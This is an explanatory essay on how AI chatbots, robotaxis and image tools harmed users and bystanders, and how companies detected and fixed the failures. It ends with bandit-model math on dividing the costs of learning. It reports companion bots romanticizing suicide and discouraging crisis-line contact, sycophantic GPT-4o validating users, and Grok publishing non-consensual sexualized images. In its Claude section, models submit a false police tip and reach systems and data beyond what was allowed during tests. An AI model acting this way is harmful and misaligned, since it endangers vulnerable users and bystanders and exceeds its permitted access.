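Character.AI, founded in 2021, let people talk to companion bots called "Characters", most of which other users had created. It was very popular with teenagers, and the company presented it as safe for anyone aged 13 or over. In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with the bots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and that the platform had caused her son's death, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family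 of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The parties later settled.

Character.AI announced a set of safety changes as news of the suit broke, months after Sewell's death. These included a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that both of the company's founders and dozens of other employees had moved to Google weeks before Garcia sued.

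Many problems remained after the changes. Soon after the suit, reporters at Futurism, the technology site where Harrison Dupré works, found a large number of bots devoted to suicide. Many had profiles that advertised skill in prevention, but in conversation they romanticized suicide, and one discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line. Harrison Dupré calls the company's approach to safety "deeply reactive". That approach suits this kind of product badly because anyone could make a new character, so removing the ones reporters had found didn't stop users from making more.

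Some evidence suggests that the failure recurred. A lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general, which became public in fuller form in October 2026, describes conversations from 2025 in which bots allegedly encouraged users, including children, to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behavior and couldn't, and notes that the company had since added safeguards. One reporter's attempts are weak evidence about a rare failure, but they are consistent with some improvement.

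In November 2025, more than a year and a half after Sewell died, Character.AI went much further and closed open-ended chat to users under 18. Unlike removing bots one at a time, this rule protects children from harmful characters that nobody has found yet, but only if the company can tell which users are children.

Character.AI's limits on minors may not last. On October 12, 2026, the company announced that it had filed for bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Two days later, 40 state attorneys general filed a notice in the case, objecting that the limits were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer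 Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They also wanted protection for users' private conversations, many of which are about mental health. A buyer would get those conversations but, as things stand, would not have to keep the safety rule that came out of them.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26. They allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and isolated him from the people close to him (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide*, 2025; Bloomberg Government). In the complaint, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

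OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing that November, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The suit also alleges that OpenAI's own systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content and that nobody stepped in (Fortune, 2025). This could be true even if OpenAI is right about the 100 referrals. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the suit, explained that the company's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages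 later give an answer it was trained not to give. The post added that some harmful content had got through because the classifier had rated it as less serious than it was.

According to the same post, when OpenAI's systems detected that a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, a small team reviewed the conversation and could call the police. OpenAI described no such review for users who might hurt themselves, and it did not refer those cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That policy is defensible, since people in despair may stop talking if they expect a police visit. But it left the chatbot's replies as the main safeguard, even in long conversations, where OpenAI knew they were least reliable.

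Microsoft had published a related warning two and a half years earlier, when it found that Bing's responses got worse in long sessions. Bing's problem was mostly its tone, while ChatGPT's was that its safety training became less effective, but long conversations brought out both. Microsoft responded with a hard limit on session length. OpenAI's first response, on August 4, was a pop-up suggesting a break.

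Those reminders arrived 115 days after Adam's death and three weeks before the suit. More followed quickly once the suit was public:

- On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month, and the company introduced them before the end of September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. Stricter rules for the teenager's chats are on by default.
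- OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering, whichever model the user had picked.
- On October 3 it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, a date given in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

The Raines had asked for three changes, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported: mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of self-harm. OpenAI introduced the parental controls within about five weeks. It later adopted age prediction, in which software estimates whether a user is under 18, instead of verification. It does not seem to have adopted automatic endings, since another family's suit was still asking for them in June 2026. People disagree about automatic endings because they stop the chatbot from making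 things worse but also cut off someone who may have nobody else to talk to at that moment. OpenAI trains its models to stay in the conversation and steer the person toward help.

Parental controls help families most when they already suspect a problem. A parent has to know that the teenager uses ChatGPT, set up the link, and get the teenager to accept it. The alert also relies on the same kind of automated detection that OpenAI had just admitted could misjudge severity. Adults had no comparable feature until 2026.

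### How many users are in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the shares of weekly users who show signs of crisis while using ChatGPT. The Decoder, a technology news site, converted these shares into numbers of people by assuming about 800 million weekly users. The last two columns below show how much OpenAI thinks its October update improved on the version of GPT-5 released in August.

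| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Fall in poor responses in actual use | Acceptable answers on a deliberately hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% | 50% before, 97% after |

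These figures give a rough idea of how many people depend on the chatbot responding well in a given week. They are not counts of people ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have been better off for having something to talk to. The categories also overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

Detecting such people is hard because they are a tiny fraction of users. Suppose that 7 users in every 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds all seven but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It will flag about ten people by mistake, more than it flags correctly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially. False flags also make it risky to act on a detection, since a company that alerted someone's family every time would often be wrong.

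The improvements look large. They measure whether ChatGPT's answers follow OpenAI's guidelines, which clinicians helped write, and not what happened to the people who read the answers. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, depending on the category. Their review is a more independent check than an automated score, although they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

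In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25 percent compared with GPT-4o. By October it was using a harder test, on which the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to conversations suggesting psychosis or mania only 27 percent of the time. OpenAI had chosen those conversations because they were likely to produce failures, so the model did much better in ordinary use. Still, the harder test is a lasting improvement, because it showed that the problem was further from being solved than the August figure suggested.

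### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected strongly, some because they had grown attached to the model, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) said these users needed more time to move their work over and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

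In the same month that OpenAI admitted GPT-4o could fail to recognize signs of dependency, it brought the model back for the people who missed it most. Some of them no doubt used it to write fiction and were in no danger. OpenAI also reduced the risk by sending sensitive conversations to safer models. But when a product makes people too attached, complaints about losing it are a poor guide to whether to withdraw it, because the users in most danger may be among those complaining.

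OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It said at the time that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. Given the size of ChatGPT's user base, that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Outside developers could keep using the model in their own products.

### Lawsuits and changes in 2026

In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). A California court began handling the cases together in early 2026. In June Kristie Carrier sued over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. She alleges that Alice told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never sent the conversations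 to a human reviewer. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version Alice used was no longer available (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026).

In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who, according to the complaint, became convinced through philosophical conversations with ChatGPT that life was suffering. The other two are by adults who say that months of conversation led them into psychosis and that they are now recovering. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

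States have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June and followed by eight more on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also argue that some of its guardrails are easy to get around, and that sycophancy and imitated emotion helped OpenAI make users dependent. OpenAI had already denied designing for dependence, writing in August 2025 that "our goal isn't to hold people's attention". In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment on the families' suits, saying that first filings often leave out important circumstances.

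The growing number of lawsuits is poor evidence of whether the fixes worked. Families need time to find the conversations, connect them to what happened and hire a lawyer, so a suit filed in 2026 may well concern a model from 2024 or 2025. Alice Carrier, for example, died in 2025. Judging the fixes would require data on how often users came to harm before and after each change, which nobody has published.

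By the end of January 2026, OpenAI had introduced age prediction in most markets. This protects teenagers whose parents never set up controls, but OpenAI presented it partly as support for a version of ChatGPT with more freedom for adults. A teenager whom the software mistakes for an adult could therefore end up with less protection than before.

OpenAI announced the main addition for adults on May 7 in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user can name a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and then trained reviewers find signs of serious risk. The feature helps only people who sign up beforehand. OpenAI also started giving the model short summaries of earlier warning signs to help it recognize danger that builds over time. OpenAI reports that these summaries improved safe responses by 39 percent on the default model of the time in tests involving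 suicide and self-harm. The summaries directly address the weakness that the company had described on the day the Raines sued.

### What prompted the fixes

Monitoring clearly produced one of these fixes, the April 2025 rollback. Bing's limits also came from watching the product in use, helped by people who blogged about their strange conversations with it. Tay's abuse was public from the start, so Microsoft needed little monitoring to notice it. Character.AI made its changes after a death and a lawsuit, and reporters and state investigators later added pressure.

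OpenAI's work on users in crisis had more mixed origins. It had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, and it introduced break reminders before any family had sued. It said it had begun building features for families earlier in 2025. But it also said it had planned to wait until after its next major update to say more, and that it published on August 26 because of "recent heartbreaking cases". A week later it set a deadline for the parental controls. The most likely explanation is that the suit sped up work already under way, though a company facing such a suit has good reason to stress that the work came first.

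OpenAI caught the flattery within days partly because the update changed how ChatGPT talked to everyone at once. Many users noticed, and staff could compare one week with the next. A suicidal crisis would barely change average ratings, because it affects a small fraction of users, it can develop over months, and the person may value the conversation that is harming them.

If his parents' account is right, the system had already flagged hundreds of messages in Adam Raine's case, but no person was responsible for acting on them, so better detection would not have been enough. Alerts to parents, introduced more than five months after Adam died, and alerts to trusted contacts, introduced almost thirteen months after, partly address this. Both work only if someone set them up before the crisis.

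| Case | People harmed | How the company found out | Time to first change | What changed | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users who met with abuse | Public posts | About a day | Microsoft took the bot offline | Yes, briefly, when Microsoft put it back online by accident |
| Bing chat, 2023 | Users who got rude or erratic replies | Feedback and blog posts during a limited preview | About ten days after launch | Limits on the length and number of chats, soon loosened | OpenAI reported a related weakness in ChatGPT's long conversations in 2025 |
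| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Users whose doubts, anger or impulses it encouraged; number unknown | Monitoring and user feedback | Two days after full release | New instructions, a rollback, and promised changes to release decisions | Milder sycophancy remained in the restored GPT-4o |
| Character.AI, from 2024 | Sewell Setzer III and, allegedly, other young users | A lawsuit, then press reports and state investigations | Months after his death, as the suit became public | Crisis-line pop-ups, later an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | Allegedly yes, in 2025 |
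| ChatGPT and users in crisis, from 2025 | Allegedly Adam Raine, Alice Carrier and others; OpenAI denies causing Adam's death | Internal flags, according to the Raine suit; also lawsuits | 115 days after Adam's death | Break reminders, parental controls, retrained models, age prediction, trusted contacts | Unclear, since many later suits concern older versions |

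## Harm to people who never used the product

Most of the people hurt in the chatbot cases were using the chatbots. But driverless cars can injure people who never ordered a ride, and an image editor can be used to alter a photograph of someone who has never heard of it. To learn from such failures, a company has to find out what happened to people who are not its customers.

### The Cruise crash

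On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit the woman and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over. As it did so, it dragged the woman about 20 feet underneath it and injured her badly.

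Cruise found out about the dragging within hours because the car had recorded it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later reported that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. At those meetings, Cruise tried to play the video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and its staff did not point out the dragging. In 2024, the company admitted filing a false report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator.

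California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, on October 24, and Cruise halted its driverless cars in the rest of the country two days later. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after a crash of this kind. Cruise estimated that the old software could cause a similar collision with a serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, rare enough for a test fleet to miss.

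The failure did not recur, but this is little evidence that the patch worked, because Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights flash, because children may be about to cross the road. In 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped bus with its lights on and stop arm out. NHTSA opened its first investigation that October, after the video appeared, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one of the Austin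 cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated the software on every affected car by November 17, 2025. It filed a formal recall of more than 3,000 vehicles on December 10. A recall for a software fault need not take any cars off the road, because the company can send the fix remotely.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of Waymo's total, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo reported the fix complete.

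The update did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. Suppose the records cover three months of school before the update and nine months after it. If the cars passed ten buses a month at first and five a month later, there would be 30 incidents before the update and 45 after it. Most would have come after the update even though it had halved the rate. Growth in Waymo's fleet, or closer attention from schools, would raise the later count further. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders can't calculate the actual change in the rate.

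Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. That may reflect later improvements, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records the car and someone else issues a ticket. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing traffic, which helps explain how the district documented so many cases. A district without cameras might have had the same problem and known much less about it.

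Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the incidents it covered were near misses. But in January 2026, NHTSA opened a separate investigation after a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, that its car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. That may well be right, and it fits with Waymo's good overall record with pedestrians, but that record does not excuse a specific fault that the company believed it had fixed.

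Because the cars in a fleet share software, they can all make the same mistake. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other, and Waymo later recalled the software responsible. A human driver who gets a ticket for passing a school bus may learn from it, but other drivers learn very little. A patch to Waymo's software can improve thousands of cars at once, but if it falls short, the fault remains in all of them.

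### Grok's edited photographs

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X at the time. In late December 2025, X began letting users have Grok edit any picture on the network without the poster's permission. Users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok often published the result in reply to the woman's own post.

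The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, examined a sample of 20,000 Grok images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate does not separate edited photographs from images Grok generated from text alone, so nobody knows how many real people the images show.

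X could have noticed the problem without a monitoring system, because the pictures were on its own site, along with complaints from the women in them. The technology site 404 Media had already reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in public replies if users asked.

On January 9, 2026, about two weeks after the surge began, X imposed its first restriction, limiting image requests in public replies to paying subscribers. Other users could still edit pictures elsewhere, including in the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On January 14, X said that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including paying subscribers. It also promised to stop users from generating such images in places where they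 were illegal.

This reduced the number of public replies but did not end the problem. Later in January, Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot ordinary photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualized versions. Grok complied with most of the requests, even when the reporters said the person pictured had not consented.

Governments had begun to act before X's second restriction. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12. California's attorney general began another on January 14 and two days later ordered xAI to stop producing such images. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on January 26. X had known about the pictures throughout, so government pressure is a likelier explanation for the second restriction than anything the company had newly learned.

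Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This treats the episode as misuse. The users who requested the pictures did wrong, but X had built the editing feature, and its own chatbot made and published the pictures. Punishing users one at a time would also have left the feature available to others.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school. More than two dozen others were injured, and the attacker died by suicide.

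In June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI's systems flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account over conversations involving gun violence, and the company banned the account after staff reviewed it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the case and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided not to because it saw no credible and imminent plan to cause serious physical harm, which was its standard for contacting police.

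A ban removes a user from the product but does little to protect anyone that user may want to hurt. In this case, the attacker got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had released the attacker's name.

On February 26, sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI described changes in a letter to the Canadian government. Its staff could now refer a case to the police even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. The company also promised a direct line to Canada's national police and better detection of banned users who come back. It said it would have reported the account it banned in June under the new rules. In April, Sam Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the police. Families of victims have since sued the company.

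It is much less certain that a report would have prevented the shooting. The police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A warning from OpenAI might have led them to look again, or they might have filed it with the earlier warnings and not acted on it. OpenAI's decision still mattered, because nobody else had the information to weigh.

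The new rules' lower threshold may also harm users, because more people who write crime fiction with ChatGPT, or vent their anger at someone they would never hurt, may have to explain themselves to the police. OpenAI had given users' privacy as its reason for not referring cases of self-harm. The argument for telling someone is stronger in cases of possible violence, because the person who may get hurt is not the one who benefits from the privacy.

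Outsiders can't easily tell whether the failure has recurred. If OpenAI wrongly decides not to report someone, the public is unlikely to hear of it unless violence follows, and even then may learn of it only because a journalist or a court obtains the records.

### Claude on other people's websites

Testing a model inside the company keeps the public from being its first users, but it does not protect outsiders if the model can reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described how its Claude models had affected organizations that had no part in the work. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and obtained data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. In one episode, Claude left 20 incomplete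 visa applications on the State Department's site.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was a police site that collects information about unsolved murders. On July 18, the model filled in the form for a real case. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that it wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall seeing someone in the area who matched the description. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

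Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). The model had sent it 72 days earlier. Anthropic notified the police nine days after the discovery, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The department had not known about the tip until then. It called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and its officials met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026).

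Nobody acted on the tip because the police site's filter had marked it as spam. The department pointed out that its safeguards had limited the effects but did not make the model's action any less serious. If the tip had got through, a detective might have spent time on it, and a family might have heard that there was a new witness. Anthropic could not have known in advance that the filter would prevent this.

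In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports the suspension. Cutting off access protects outsiders from these evaluations whether or not Anthropic can predict what a model will try next, but it makes the tests less realistic. It also doesn't affect agents that customers run on the live web, so for those Anthropic has to rely on the training and on other safeguards.

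Anthropic already had a warning from its cybersecurity tests. On July 30, it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during those tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, and that the models involved included Mythos 5, one of its most powerful, and an internal research model. The false tip was 12 days old on July 30, but it came from a different kind of test, and Anthropic didn't find it for another two months. The visa applications continued into August. Anthropic seems to have learned from the first failures mainly in cybersecurity tests, where it was already looking, while similar problems went unnoticed in other tests that used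 the live internet.

Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. Nothing public contradicts this, though the White House used harsher language, describing "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. It also said, citing Anthropic, that the activity had stopped. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government now requires AI companies to disclose such incidents. That should shorten the delay between discovery and disclosure, but it cannot shorten the time before discovery, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip.

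### What sets bystanders apart

| Case | People affected | How the company found out | Time to first change | What changed | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | A pedestrian, badly injured | The car's own recordings, within hours | 22 days, when California suspended its permits | Driverless service halted, then a software recall | No, but driverless service never resumed |
| Waymo and school buses, from 2025 | Children near stopped buses; the recall filing reported no collisions | Video, school districts and a federal investigation | Weeks after the investigation opened | A software update and a recall | Yes, most incidents that NHTSA identified came after the update |
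| Grok, 2025–26 | People, mostly women, whose photographs users had sexualized | Public posts and complaints | About two weeks after the surge began | A limit to paying users, then a wider block | Yes, reporters could still make such images after the block |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | Eight people killed and more than two dozen injured | OpenAI had flagged and banned the account eight months earlier | Announced 16 days after the shooting | Broader rules for alerting police and a search for returning users | Unknown |
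| Claude on real websites, 2026 | Philadelphia police and other website owners; no known injuries | Anthropic's own review, 72 days after the false tip | By October 9, 83 days after the tip | No live internet access in internal evaluations, and changes to training | Similar actions continued into August; Anthropic says they have stopped |

Most of the tools that companies use to protect users depend on the user's account. OpenAI can remind a user to take a break, send a sensitive conversation to a safer model, or notify a trusted contact. It had no such connection to the students in Tumbler Ridge. Waymo can warn its passengers about a fault in its cars, but it has no way to reach the parents of every child who takes a school bus. To protect bystanders, a company has to change the system, restrict its users, or tell an outside body such as the police.

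Bystanders also have no feedback button, and users can approve of output that harms them. A user who asked Grok to undress a classmate and got the picture would presumably have rated the answer highly, and a company that trained on that rating would make the problem worse. A passenger whose Waymo goes around a stopped school bus may likewise be pleased to arrive sooner, despite the danger to children. Users' approval of GPT-4o's flattery was also a poor guide, but to their own interests rather than someone else's.

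Users who dislike a product can usually stop using it, and the threat of losing them gives the company a reason to listen. Bystanders can avoid the product only by giving up something unrelated to it, and even that may not work. To avoid Waymo's cars, pedestrians would have to avoid the streets where they drive. A woman who left X in January 2026 could still appear in an edited photograph, since anyone with a copy could upload it again.

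People who never used the product often don't know there is anything to avoid. The woman in San Francisco knew that a car had hit her, but only Cruise had the data to explain why it moved again. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days without knowing that an AI model had written it. Anthropic did not name the organizations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but people who rely on those organizations can't tell from the report whether it concerns them.

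In three of these cases, the company had the crucial information before the people affected did. Cruise had the video, OpenAI had the flagged account, and Anthropic had the records of its tests. For failures like these, more monitoring does little for bystanders unless the company also has to act on what it finds or tell someone who will. Waymo's school bus problem came to light differently because the schools had their own evidence and a regulator to take it to, but few bystanders have a school district's cameras or staff.

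Bystanders have not accepted any terms of service, so they have not agreed to limits on where or how they can sue. This can be uncertain when the product is part of a social network that the injured person already uses. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualized images that Grok made of her. xAI countersued, arguing that its terms of service required her to sue in Texas.

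## How the costs of learning are distributed

The cost of exploration is what people lose when they receive an option that turns out to be worse and others learn from the result. In a drug trial, the patients who get the inferior treatment bear this loss. With chatbots and driverless cars, users and bystanders bear it when they encounter a fault before the company fixes it.

Mathematical work on exploration suggests that the way of learning that causes the least total harm can place all of that harm on the people who already have the worst options.

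### The grouped bandit model

Statisticians study exploration through "bandit" problems, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and must choose between playing the one that looks best and trying the others to learn more. Regret is how much less the gambler wins than if they had always played the best machine.

Baek and Farias (2021) added groups to this problem in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*. In their model, a single decision-maker, such as the organizer of a clinical trial, meets people one at a time. Each person belongs to a known group, and each group has a list of options, some of which it shares with other groups. The decision-maker picks an option for each person, sees how well it works, and uses the result to choose for people who come later. A group's total regret is its share of the cost of exploration.

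In the simplest case, two groups, A and B, share an option that is bad for everyone, and each has one better option of its own. B's own option is the best of the three. The decision-maker has to try the shared option often enough to be confident that it is worse.

How often depends on how much worse it is. Suppose that results vary around their average according to a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and that the decision-maker already knows how good the two better options are. If the shared option falls short of a group's better option by Δ, then over a long run of T people the decision-maker needs about

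*(2 / Δ²) × log T*

trials of it, where log is the natural logarithm. Each trial costs Δ, so the group loses (2 / Δ) × log T in all. A small gap takes many trials to detect, but each of those trials costs little.

This example applies Baek and Farias's formulas to invented numbers. The shared option falls short by 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. If each learns alone, A needs 200 log T trials and loses 20 log T. (If T is a million, log T is about 14, so A needs roughly 2,800 trials.) B needs only about 22 log T trials and loses about 6.7 log T.

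If the groups share what they learn, 200 log T trials are enough for both. Each trial causes a loss of 0.1 in group A or 0.3 in group B, so the total loss is lowest when group A undergoes all the trials. Group A then loses 20 log T, the same as it would have lost alone, while group B loses nothing and so gets the whole benefit of cooperating.

Baek and Farias proved that this happens much more generally. When one group's best option is worse than every other group's, any policy that minimizes total regret in the long run leaves that group no better off than if it had learned alone. A standard algorithm can produce this result without anyone intending it. The algorithm gives people the shared option whenever an optimistic estimate of its value exceeds the value of their own best alternative. The estimate rises while nobody tries the option. Because A's best alternative is worth less than B's,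 the estimate reaches A's value first. Someone in A then tries the option, and the estimate drops before it reaches B's value.

### A fairer division and its price

To divide the losses more fairly, Baek and Farias used a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining problems in 1950. A group's gain is how much less it loses than it would have lost alone, and the solution is the division that makes the product of the groups' gains as large as possible. If any group gains nothing, the product is zero, so the solution leaves a group with no gain only if there is no alternative. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions: no group can gain more without another gaining less, groups in identical positions are treated alike, the units each group uses for its gains don't affect the result, and neither does removing a division that the rule would not have picked.

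In the example, moving *x* log T trials from A to B gives A a gain of 0.1*x* and leaves B with a gain of 6.7 − 0.3*x*. The product of the two gains is largest when *x* is about 11. The table compares this transfer with the alternatives. All figures are multiples of log T.

| | Trials on A | Trials on B | A's loss | B's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 200 | 22.2 | 20 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
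| Least total loss | 200 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 188.9 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 3.3 | 22.2 |
| Equal losses | 150 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

A still bears most of the loss under the Nash solution, because each trial moved to B causes three times as much loss as it would in A. With an equal split, B would lose more than twice what it would have lost alone, and the total loss would be higher than without cooperation, even though equal losses may sound fairer. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) studies the kind of rule that makes the largest loss of any group as small as possible, which would produce the equal split here.

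The Nash solution raises the total loss by 11 percent, from 20 to 22.2. This lowers what the groups jointly save by cooperating from a possible 6.7 to 4.4, a reduction of one third. Baek and Farias call this fraction the price of fairness. In their simulations, its medians ranged from 1.5 to 7.3 percent when they distributed options among groups at random, and from 33 to 52 percent in cases they built to be lopsided.

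Sometimes there is no loss to divide. If the shared option is bad for B but best for A, the decision-maker learns all about it from A's ordinary use, and nobody in A loses anything. An AI company is in this position when it learns from conversations that went well.

### The warfarin study

Baek and Farias also applied their method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies between patients by up to a factor of ten. A wrong dose can cause severe harm. They took records of about 5,700 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error, and calculated how the losses would have been distributed among the patients if an algorithm had been learning whether to give each one a low, medium or high dose.

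The researchers sorted the patients into three racial groups, labeled only A, B and C. When total regret was minimized, group C bore 71.1 of the 78.6 units of loss, or about 90 percent. Pooling the data saved C only 7.6 units compared with learning alone, while it saved B 69.2. Under the Nash solution, C's saving more than tripled to 24.6, B's fell to 49.4, and the total saving fell by 0.8 percent. When the researchers grouped the same patients by age instead, the Nash solution reduced the total saving by about 6 percent.

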